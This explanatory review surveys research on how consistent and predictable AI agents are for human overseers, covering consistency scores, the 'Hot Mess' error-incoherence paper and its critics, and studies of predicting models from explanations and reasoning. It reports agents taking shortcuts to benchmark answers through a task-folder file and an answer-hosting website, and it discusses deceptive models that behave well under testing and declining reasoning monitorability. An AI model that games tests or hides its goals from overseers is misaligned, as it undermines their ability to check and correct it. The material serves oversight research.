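Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online dashboard, uses the corrected formula. Its outcome consistency scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs per task, the chance that two runs of the same task end differently is 0.625 times one minus the score. That chance is about 28% for the least consistent agent and 8% for the most consistent.

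Outcome consistency doesn't measure how good an agent is. The least accurate agent on the dashboard completes only 17% of tasks but scores 0.80 because it fails so regularly, which makes its results easy to predict.

### The same kinds of action in a different order

The study also compared the agents' trajectories using two measures. Distribution consistency is based on how often each type of action occurs in each run. Sequence consistency is based on how many actions one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one run into another, relative to the length of the longer run. Suppose an agent reads a file, searches the web, reads another file and edits it. In a second run, it searches first, then reads twice and edits. Both runs contain the same types of action in the same proportions, so distribution consistency is 1. Sequence consistency is 0.5 because turning one run into the other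 takes two changes and each run has four actions.

On the dashboard, distribution consistency averages about 0.84 across the 15 agents and sequence consistency about 0.70, and distribution consistency is higher for every agent. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when" and attribute it to unstable planning. Part of the gap comes from how they defined the measures, since two runs with the same order always have the same proportions, but runs with the same proportions can differ in order. Still, an overseer should expect to be better at predicting which tools an agent will use than when it will use them.

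An agent can also call the same tools in the same order but with different arguments. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) therefore separates the sequence of tools from their arguments. It suggests that training on tool use teaches models which tool to call more clearly than which arguments to use, so the arguments vary more from run to run. The arguments often matter more for oversight, because the same delete command can remove a temporary file or a customer's records.

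The same agent's use of money, time and other resources also varied when it repeated a task. The dashboard's scores for resource consistency correspond roughly to a standard deviation of 21% to 39% of average use.

### Larger models and newer models

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and so varies more in which one it uses. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

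In the corrected scores, the four most accurate agents on the dashboard, which complete 75% to 80% of tasks, also have the highest outcome consistency. But one of them has the second-lowest sequence consistency. An agent can therefore become more predictable in whether it succeeds without the sequence of its actions becoming more predictable.

The researchers conclude that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Their combined reliability score, which covers consistency, predictability and robustness (how well an agent copes with changed conditions), has risen moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The score depends on how they chose and weighted its parts, and they used only one scaffold for each set of tasks.

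To test robustness, the researchers made tools fail at random, changed the format of data and rephrased the instructions. Most agents handled failing tools well, but rephrasing caused more trouble. On the dashboard, accuracy with rephrased instructions ranges from 76% to 96% of accuracy with the original ones. Users word their requests differently, so repeating one exact prompt underestimates how much an agent will vary in use.

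Rabanser and colleagues accept that consistency will follow as models improve, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but they point out that current agents are far from perfect. In their blog post, they estimate that agents would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stopped mattering in unsupervised, high-stakes work. An agent with 90% accuracy on each task has a 12% chance of completing 20 independent tasks without a failure, while one with 99.9% accuracy has a 98% chance.

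The study also shows that a correct outcome can hide unwanted steps. When the researchers checked their software for GAIA, they found that agents could reach the correct answers through a file in the task folder. In many cases, agents had also gone straight to a website that hosted a copy of the answers. The final version of the software blocks both routes.

### An agent's confidence in its own results

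Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" to mean whether an agent's confidence matches its success, which is a narrower sense than an overseer might expect. After each task, they asked the agent to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that its result was correct. They did not ask anyone to predict the agent's actions. Because the rating came after the task, it could help an overseer decide whether to check the work, but not whether to let the agent start.

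The study measures two aspects of this confidence separately:

- *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the success rate.
- *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on each one is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help an overseer decide which results to check.

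Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination has generally improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than earlier ones. The researchers suggest success is easier to judge on tau-bench because its tasks are more structured and the simulated customer's reactions provide feedback.

On the dashboard, calibration ranges from 0.36 to 0.93 and discrimination only from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent, which completes 80% of tasks, scores 0.80 for calibration but 0.54 for discrimination. An overseer who had time to check only this agent's lowest-confidence results would do little better than by picking results at random.

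A third score combines both aspects. It is one minus the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the ratings. The same agent scores 0.81. An overseer who ignored its ratings and assumed an 80% chance of success on every task would score 0.84. For this agent, the success rate in past runs therefore predicts the next result better than the agent's own ratings do.

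## Whether failures are random or systematic

An overseer might learn to expect an agent's failures if it fails in the same way every time, but an agent that fails a task in some runs and completes it in others fails at least partly by chance. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error is systematic and how much is random. They wanted to know how very capable AI systems will fail. Such a system might consistently pursue a wrong goal, or it might be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

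### Splitting the error in two

The study uses a standard formula from statistics, the bias-variance decomposition:

error = bias² + variance

The error is the average squared distance between the model's outputs and the right answer. Bias is the distance between the model's average output and the right answer. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual outputs and their average. Statisticians usually apply the formula to a model that they retrain many times, but Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and sampled it repeatedly. They call the random share of the error its error incoherence:

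error incoherence = variance / error

At 0, every run errs in the same way. At 1, the errors cancel out on average.

Suppose an agent completes a task in 70% of runs, and each run scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average score is 0.7, which is 0.3 short of a perfect score, so the squared bias is 0.09. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The error is the sum of the two, 0.30, and the incoherence is the fraction of the error that comes from variance, 0.7. If the agent completes the task in only 10% of runs, the squared bias is 0.81, the variance is 0.09 and the incoherence is 0.1.

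In both cases the incoherence equals the success rate. This is true of any single pass/fail task, because a success rate of p gives a variance of p(1 − p) and an error of 1 − p. An overseer who already knows the success rate on such a task therefore learns nothing more from the incoherence.

The paper calculates incoherence for a whole set of questions, by adding up the variances and dividing by the sum of the errors. For pass/fail tasks this gives

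Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

which is still an average success rate, but one that gives each task a weight equal to its failure rate. It can therefore separate agents that have the same ordinary success rate:

| Agent's record on ten tasks | Average success rate | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of success on every task | 70% | 0.7 |
| Always solves four, 50% chance on the other six | 70% | 0.5 |
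| Always solves seven, never solves the other three | 70% | 0 |
| 10% chance of success on every task | 10% | 0.1 |

If an overseer picks a failed run at random, the incoherence is the chance that another run of the same task would succeed. The paper's method of aggregation therefore only partly solves the problem, because the result shows whether failures concentrate on certain tasks but still depends on how often the agent succeeds.

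Multiple-choice questions give more information than pass/fail scores because wrong answers can differ. If a model answers a four-option question correctly in 10% of runs and picks the same wrong option in all the others, its incoherence is 0.1. If it instead spreads its wrong answers evenly over the three wrong options, its incoherence is 0.4. Pass/fail scoring treats all failures alike, so an agent that fails nine runs in ten by deleting the backups has the same incoherence, 0.1, as an agent that fails nine runs in ten in nine different ways.

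For the main multiple-choice results, the leading commercial models had to state a probability for each option, and the researchers measured error with a KL-divergence version of the formula. A model that assigned 25% to each of four options in every run would have an incoherence of zero. Low incoherence can therefore mean that a model is consistently unsure rather than consistently wrong.

### Models and tasks

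The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered each question at least 30 times. They ran the tests in summer 2025, and developers have since released much more capable models.

| Test | What the model does | What counts as the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Answers multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) or general knowledge (MMLU) | The correct option |
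| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes software problems with command-line tools | Code that passes every unit test |
| Safety questionnaires | Answers questions about, for example, being switched off or having its goals changed | The answer that the test's designers consider safe |
| Synthetic optimiser | Imitates, step by step, an algorithm that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function | The lowest point |

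### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

The researchers sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, and SWE-bench tasks by how many actions it took. Incoherence rose with length on every kind of task. On GPQA, it rose almost identically for Qwen3 models of all sizes, although the larger ones answered more questions correctly. On SWE-bench, o3-mini had the lowest incoherence on short tasks but the steepest rise, while o4-mini started higher and rose less.

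If a set of pass/fail tasks becomes uniformly harder, incoherence falls, as it does from 0.7 to 0.1 in the table. The arithmetic above therefore does not support one reader's online comment that the result is trivial because models reason for longer about harder questions, harder tasks produce more mistakes, and mistakes are random. SWE-bench scores each unit test as a pass or a fail, so the rise in incoherence there means that failures in longer tasks were more often on tests that the agent passed in other runs.

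The researchers also compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer runs had similar accuracy to the shorter ones but much higher incoherence. An unusually long run is therefore weak evidence that the answer is wrong, but if it is wrong, another long run is more likely to produce a different answer.

This does not show that length causes the inconsistency. A model may write more because it made an uncertain choice early on. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, which allow or encourage longer reasoning, accuracy on GPQA improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

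When a questionnaire asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposing answers in almost every sample. The researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the dataset, but it shows how little one can learn from a single answer. In another version, the researchers removed the answer options, converted the free-text answers into vectors and measured the distances between them. These distances mostly grew as the reasoning got longer. These results concern what models write about themselves, which may differ from what they do when they can act.

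### Larger models and averaged answers

Model size had no such consistent effect, and it predicted incoherence less well than reasoning length did. On easy MMLU questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest questions.

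In the synthetic task, the researchers trained small networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters and let each one take 2,048 steps. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so variance made up a growing share of their remaining error. This variance came from using 4,096 different starting points, unlike the variation between repeated runs on the same question. Because the networks always picked the most likely token, an overseer with a copy of the network could in principle have predicted every path exactly.

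The paper also includes an earlier survey of 15 people. Four of them listed 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models, five ranked the list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings are evidence about people's impressions, not about how AI systems behave.

The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, the variance, which is the random part of the error, fell in inverse proportion to group size, and the bias did not change. For a question with a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.21, averaging ten answers would cut the error from 0.30 to 0.11. With a squared bias of 0.81 and a variance of 0.09, even unlimited averaging could cut it only from 0.90 to 0.81.

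Voting can make a systematic error worse. If a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, a majority vote among three samples is right only 2.8% of the time. If the model is right 70% of the time, the same vote raises accuracy to 78%. Hägele and colleagues also note that averaging is impractical for agents acting in the world, because an agent usually cannot undo its actions and start again.

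### The dispute over "coherence"

The LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objected that the ratio ignores the size of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an incoherence of over 99.9% although it almost never errs, and a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. This is correct, but the measure is meant to describe the make-up of errors separately from their frequency, so an overseer needs to know the error rate as well. Under the post, a co-author replied that high incoherence would still be the better situation, because a model would not pursue a wrong goal consistently from one run to the next. That advantage is small where a single run can do the damage.

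The critic also called the paper's account of model size selective. The abstract stresses that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", but the critic found that coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most experiments. The critic had first claimed this for almost every experiment, then softened the claim after another reader objected. The co-author answered that two of the three main comparisons, the survey and the synthetic task, show a robust link between intelligence and incoherence. The third comparison, which used actual language models, gave mixed results, so the evidence does not support a general rule in either direction.

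The most serious disagreement is about superintelligence. The paper links bias to pursuing a wrong goal, but a small network that misses the lowest point does so because it lacks ability, not because it has a different goal. Likewise, a model that repeats the same wrong answer in a science test may have learned a false fact. The critic adds that a deceptive model could behave well throughout testing, so its few errors would look random. The co-author replied that such a model would count as biased because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. But the measurement would show this only if the tests included a situation in which the model acted on its hidden goal.

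The co-author also defended extrapolation because trends in small systems have often continued in much larger ones. Those trends were in the overall loss of language models, however, and the results for size are too mixed to show a clear trend in incoherence that could be extrapolated. Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to randomise. A poker player who bluffs at random still has a fixed goal, but would appear incoherent to someone who scored only the individual bets. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the experiments' results also fit a hypothesis unrelated to the models, so they cannot establish what the models are like.

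One of the study's researchers conceded part of the criticism, writing that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. "Inconsistency" would be more exact, since the measure rises as errors become less consistent. *From drift to hot mess failures*, a later LessWrong post, uses the narrower label.

The revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* changes the wording more than the claims. The conference abstract used the word "incoherence" and described models as becoming more incoherent. The revised abstract uses "error-incoherence" and describes the models' failures that way, although several headings in the paper still describe the models as incoherent. The formula is the same, and the abstract still predicts that future AI systems are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. Hägele and colleagues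 qualify their claims more in their revised blog post. They call the relation between intelligence and incoherence inconsistent, describe their results as only "a piece of evidence" about future failures, and acknowledge that the method needs a well-defined target, which limits what it can measure about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

### What each kind of failure means for an overseer

The distinction is useful in practice whether or not the argument about superintelligence holds. Suppose an agent deletes the backups in 10% of its tasks. If it does this whenever the disk is nearly full and never otherwise, an overseer who has noticed the pattern can predict each deletion and take over the task when the disk fills up. If every task carries the same 10% risk, the overseer can expect about ten deletions in 100 tasks but can't predict in which tasks they will happen.

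The two cases also call for different checks. An overseer could have two copies of the agent each propose a plan and look closely whenever the plans differ. If the deletions are random and independent, the copies will disagree in 18% of tasks and both propose a deletion in only 1%. If a full disk triggers the deletion, the copies will always agree, so the comparison will catch nothing and the overseer would need another check, such as human review. Removing the agent's permission to delete backups works in both cases.

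Overseers can predict a systematic error only after someone has seen it. A single test with a full disk would reveal the systematic error here, but thousands of runs with half-empty disks would not. The random error can appear under any conditions, though overseers need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Some apparently random errors also have causes that an overseer could observe. In the GPQA and MMLU experiments, the 30 samples for each question used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt, with three samples per set. The reported variance therefore includes the effects of both the examples and sampling. An overseer who could see the prompt might learn which examples tend to cause errors, and predict those errors. The overseer could predict only how often errors would occur among samples from an identical prompt, not which samples would contain them.

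## How well people and other models foresee an agent's behaviour

A regular pattern in an agent's behaviour helps an overseer only if somebody notices it and applies it to the next case. To find out how often this happens, researchers have asked people, language models and statistical programs to predict what a model will do, and scored the predictions. Most of these tests cover answers to single questions, which are easy to score, and only a few cover agents that act over many steps.

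Each score needs a baseline, which is the score a predictor could get with less information. If a model answers "yes" to 80% of questions, someone who always predicts "yes" is right 80% of the time without knowing anything else about the model.

### Which questions people expect a model to get right

People often decide what to use a model for after trying it on a few questions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and then asked again. This is outcome prediction, because participants judged whether the answer would be right without having to say what it would be.

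The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most random pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one did not change what people expected of the other. When it did, the changes followed a pattern that BERT, a small language model, could learn. Given one pair that changed people's expectations and one that did not, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a baseline that used only whether the model's first answer was correct.

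People's expectations followed regular patterns but were often wrong. Llama 2 70B, for example, calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed a basic arithmetic question that people had come to expect it to get right. To compare eight models, the researchers used BERT to estimate what people would expect and checked these estimates against the models' actual answers. For a user who would rely on a model at 50% confidence, expectations fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. For a user who requires 99% confidence, misplaced trust counts far more, and expectations fitted GPT-4 worst, with a score of 0.379 compared with 0.392 for Alpaca 7B, a much smaller model. The gap is small and depends on estimated beliefs, so it is weak evidence that more capable models are harder to predict. But greater capability did not make the models easier to predict where mistakes have serious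 consequences.

Zhou and colleagues (2024) reported a related problem in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*. Models failed more often on questions people considered harder, but they still made mistakes on questions people found easy, so users could not pick a level of difficulty below which they could safely stop checking. The models in both studies are now several years old, and users have had time to revise their expectations.

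### Predicting an answer from an explanation

An overseer can also ask a model to explain its answer to a question, then use the question, answer and explanation to predict how the model will answer a changed version of the question. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. For example, if a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, an overseer who knows that pigs are omnivores should predict that the model will say pigs can use chopsticks. The overseer has to predict the exact answer, but there are usually only two possible answers.

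Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether readers could use a model's explanation of one answer to predict its answer to a changed version of the question. They used yes/no questions that require some general knowledge, and excluded cases where readers said the explanation implied nothing about the changed question. Readers' predictions matched GPT-3.5's answers about 77% of the time and GPT-4's 81% to 84% of the time. The experiment had no baseline without explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations helped. Their content did matter, though, because the match fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made a model argue for the answer it had rejected.

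Chen and colleagues also asked people how plausible each explanation was. Plausibility had almost no relation to how well an explanation predicted the model's other answers, with a correlation of about 0.02. Sounding right is therefore a poor test of whether an explanation will help an overseer predict the model.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing baseline by first asking 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's yes/no answers to changed questions without seeing its explanations. The volunteers then predicted again with the explanations. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for each way of changing the question.

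| Change to the question | Example of a changed question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different quantity word | Do *some* birds fly? | 82% | 84% |
| A related term | Could a cheetah outrun a *sports* car? | 76% | 80% |
| Added context | Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet? | 76% | 82% |
| A reversed assumption | If France had a president and no king, would the president visit Berlin? | 36% | 40% |
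| Rewritten by a language model (average of three models) | | 53% | 53% |
| All questions | | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. However, the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the new question.

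Many volunteers assumed that the model would give the same answer as before. This works well if the question has barely changed, but it may explain why they did worse than a coin toss on questions with a reversed assumption, where the explanation often did not cover the changed condition. An overseer who has read an agent's explanation in a familiar case faces the same difficulty when the next case differs in a way the explanation did not cover.

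Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. These models could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from answering questions they would otherwise have skipped. On the questions people also answered, the language model's predictions agreed with people's only about 60% of the time. Tests with a language model as the reader are therefore informative about automated monitoring but a poor guide to what a person would learn from the same text.

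### Explanations from newer models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model chose between two answers in cases from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its choice. Five language models then predicted how it would answer for another real case that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age. In the baseline condition, the predictors saw the original question and answer but no explanation.

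Explanations from every model improved the predictions, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. A predictor that is already right most of the time has little room to improve, so the researchers also calculated the share of its errors that the explanations removed:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% removes a third of the errors. Explanations removed 11% to 37% of the errors, depending on the model.

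No explanation can remove errors that arise because the model answers the same question differently from one run to the next. The researchers sampled two open models repeatedly to estimate how well a predictor would do if it always knew the model's most likely answer. Such a predictor would remove 78% of the baseline errors for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, whereas explanations removed about 35% for each. This variation therefore accounts for about a third of the errors that remained after explanations for Qwen and about a seventh for Gemma. A better explanation or a better reader could in principle have prevented the rest.

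In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. An overseer who took the stated principle as a strict rule would have expected the model never to swerve.

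Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas like this one, where they removed 6% of the errors, and most with diabetes diagnoses, where they removed 43%. Mayne and colleagues note that their measure is an average and gives no guarantee about the worst case. They also did not test models with a reason to hide how they decide.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cautions that language models used as predictors can bypass the explanations they are supposed to use. A predictor that has already learned how models tend to answer can score well whatever the explanation contains, so its accuracy reveals something about the explanation only when compared with its accuracy without one.

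### Models that predict themselves

A model might have information about its own behaviour that an outside observer cannot easily get. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking models about answers they had not yet given. The questions included whether the model's answer to a prompt would be an even number, what the answer's second character would be, and whether the model would choose the option that brings more wealth. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers then ran the prompt to see what it actually did.

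Without special training, models predicted behaviour about as well as a baseline that always gives the most common answer to that type of question. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and trained a second model on the same examples. On new sets of prompts, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. More examples did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000.

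A further experiment suggests that the models had not just memorised facts about themselves. The researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, but gave it no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

The failures matter more to an overseer. When models had to predict a feature of a long text they would write, such as the name of a story's main character, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Self-knowledge also didn't help Llama predict whether it would change its answer under pressure from the user, a question closer to oversight. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. Guessing would have given 50%. Binder and colleagues also point out that anyone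 who wants to know what a model does with a prompt can run it. Self-prediction would be useful mainly where a trial run is impossible or expensive, as with long tasks, but it has so far failed on long outputs.

Mayne and colleagues looked for the same advantage in newer models. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations removed 30% to 36% of the predictors' errors, and the substitutes removed 28% to 33%. The models' own explanations were consistently better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Predictors could have learned most of the same information from another capable model's explanation of the same answer.

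Developers can also change the behaviour to match the explanation. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains models so that the rules they state agree with what they do. The accuracy of an outside predictor that never saw the rules rose from 73.0% to 78.5% when the training changed the model's behaviour, but stayed at about 73% when it changed only the stated rules. One likely reason is that following a vague rule pushed the model towards the generic good behaviour that an outsider would expect anyway. The model may have followed its rules only on the training prompts, so an overseer would still need to test it on new ones.

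### Predicting an agent's next move

When an agent acts step by step, observers may be trying to work out its goal as well as its next action. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) separates these two tasks. A motion is predictable if it matches what observers expect when they know the goal, and legible if it lets observers who do not know the goal work it out quickly.

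Predictability can conflict with legibility, which is how clearly an action reveals the agent's goal. Suppose a robot arm is equally likely to reach for a cup on the left or one just to its right. It starts on a nearly straight path in 60% of reaches for the left cup and 50% of reaches for the right one. Someone who sees a straight path can be only 55% sure that the arm is reaching for the left cup (0.6 divided by 1.1). If the arm swings wide to the left in 10% of reaches for the left cup and 1% of reaches for the right, someone who sees that swing can be 91% sure, even though few would have predicted it. Predictable steps help an overseer who set the task and trusts the agent to pursue it, but an overseer who is unsure what the agent is trying to do learns more from legible ones.

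Few experiments have asked people to predict a reinforcement-learned agent's next action. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson and colleagues showed 124 people an agent playing a simple strategy game and had them predict its choices. One group saw no explanations, and the others saw which parts of the screen influenced the agent, how much reward of each type it expected, or both. Only the group that saw both gave significantly better descriptions of how the agent worked than the group that saw no explanations. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) picked out short clips of moments when an agent's choice of action mattered most to its reward. These clips helped people judge which of several Pac-Man agents played better. This is closer to predicting outcomes than actions, because someone could judge which agent plays better without being able to predict its next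 move.

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, compared how well people and machines predict an agent's exact actions. People watched an agent take 20 steps in a grid world with six possible actions, then predicted its next five. Some agents followed one of ten short programs written by the researchers, such as one for patrolling the grid. A person controlled each of the other agents, acting out one of the same routines.

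The researchers' own predictor, ROTE, has a language model write many short programs that could have produced the observed path. It combines the programs' predictions, giving more weight to programs that fit the path better. ROTE assigns a high probability to the action each program chooses and splits the rest equally among the other actions. If the chosen action gets 0.9 and each of the other five gets 0.02, a program that matched nine of ten observed actions counts 45 times as much (0.9 / 0.02) as one that matched eight, assuming both started with equal weight. A few observations can therefore eliminate most of the candidates.

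ROTE predicted more accurately than three baselines: a network trained to imitate agents, a method that infers an agent's beliefs and goals, and a language model that predicted the next action directly. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from people's, but only 25 people predicted the human-controlled agents, too few to show that ROTE and people are equally accurate. ROTE did better than people on repetitive routines, such as moving up when possible and otherwise down, but worse when the agent had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. When the same agent appeared in a new layout, the programs ROTE had already inferred still predicted better than the baselines, though less accurately than in the original layout.

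Jha and colleagues also tested ROTE on language model agents doing household chores in a simulator. It again beat the baselines at predicting which of 19 tools an agent would use next, but the researchers did not test people on this task. They also did not predict the tools' arguments, which often matter more for oversight than the choice of tool. None of the agents in the study had learned its behaviour by reinforcement learning, and a policy that nobody wrote by hand may not correspond to any short program.

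### Predicting decisions from a few earlier ones

A statistical predictor can use some of a model's decisions to forecast others, without an explanation or theory of how the model works. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single number per case is enough to make such forecasts. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, up to 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment turned out. For each case, they asked the model for three assessments of how likely something was and 13 yes/no decisions that depended on it, such as whether to accept a bet.

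Their predictor assumes that the model acts as if it held one degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1, about each case. The probability p of deciding "yes" then follows

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b · log(z / (1 − z))

where a and b are constants fitted to each type of decision. Together, they determine the belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and b determines how sharply its behaviour changes there. Suppose this threshold is a belief of one third. If b is 1, a model with a belief of 0.5 says yes 67% of the time, so its decisions remain hard to predict. If b is 5, it says yes 97% of the time at a belief of 0.5 and 3% of the time at 0.2, and only cases near the threshold are uncertain. The more capable models in the study behaved more like the second example.

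To test the predictor, the researchers used a model's assessments of a new case to estimate z, and then forecast its decisions about the same case. They also did the reverse. They scored the forecasts in two ways:

- *Concordance* is the share of pairs of cases that the forecasts put in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95.
- *R²* is the share of the variation that the forecasts explain. Always forecasting the average scores zero, and the most capable models scored between 0.6 and 0.9.

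Both scores were much lower for weaker models. The predictor gave probabilities for exact but simple choices, and its results are among the best in this field. More capable models were easier to predict here, in contrast to the evidence on GPT-4 and human expectations. However, the predictor had a large advantage because it had already seen how the model responded to other questions about the same patient or the same game, whereas people in Vafa and colleagues' study had seen an answer to a different question.

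An overseer may not need all 16 responses. For the best models, a single numerical probability gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that the other responses gave together. This probability helps forecast what the model will decide, which is separate from whether the decision will be right. For the most capable models, the predictor also worked well on an area and a way of posing the decision that were not used to fit it. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the decision was described as a bet, even with equivalent stakes, so an overseer would have to fit the predictor separately for each kind of wording.

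These were single decisions with two options and one unknown fact. Cuhel, Za and Panos, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, studied scenarios from game theory, where the result also depends on what others do and agents can cooperate with or exploit one another. They analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. From a model's behaviour in only five to ten calibration scenarios, they forecast its behaviour in other scenarios with an average R² of 0.51, which means the forecasts explained about half of the variation. The highest R² was 0.70. This accuracy may be enough to identify a model that tends to exploit its partners, but an overseer could not rely on it to approve a particular move.

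Overseers have to calibrate their predictions on the model they are overseeing. Cuhel and colleagues found that different model families reacted in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational. An overseer who measured the effect on one family and assumed it held for another could get even its direction wrong.

### How far written reasoning foretells what follows

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, so an overseer can read it in time to intervene. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared this kind of text with other explanations. Three small open models answered questions about a passage, and GPT-5 mini predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 mini saw the first question and answer but no explanation. The table gives the increase in exactly correct predictions over this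 baseline, in percentage points.

| What the predictor also saw | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| The sentence in the passage that most influenced the answer | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| The word that most influenced the answer | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Reasoning written before the answer was by far the most useful. But when GPT-5 mini read Llama's reasoning and predicted the other models' answers, its accuracy rose by 18.2 points on average. About three quarters of the benefit therefore seems to have come from information about the passage, which would help to predict any competent model. This may be why the two earlier experiments with general-knowledge questions, by Chen and colleagues and by Hong and Roth, found no clear advantage for such reasoning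 over explanations written after the answer.

Smolin and Wilder measured more directly how much a model's reasoning determines what it does next. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five pieces of reasoning about the same case, and sampled several probability estimates after each one. About half of the variation in these estimates was between pieces of reasoning, and the rest was between samples that followed the same piece. Reading the full reasoning from the current run would therefore help an overseer but leave considerable uncertainty. Reasoning from an earlier run of the same task is a weaker guide, because the model may reason differently this time.

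These experiments measure how well reasoning predicts answers, estimates and simple decisions. An agent's reasoning can also leave out what matters about its next action, and newer models may do this more. In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability (how well an observer can detect what a model is doing from evidence such as its written reasoning) had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. Results from small open models therefore cannot show how much an overseer would miss when reading Astra's reasoning. To find out, someone would have to repeat the comparison with Astra and score predictions of its actions made with and without access to its reasoning.

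## Statistical forecasts of rare behaviour from small tests

A release decision depends on how often a model will do something harmful across all its users. If the harmful behaviour is rare, a test of ordinary size will probably contain no examples of it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions every day.

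### What a clean test leaves open

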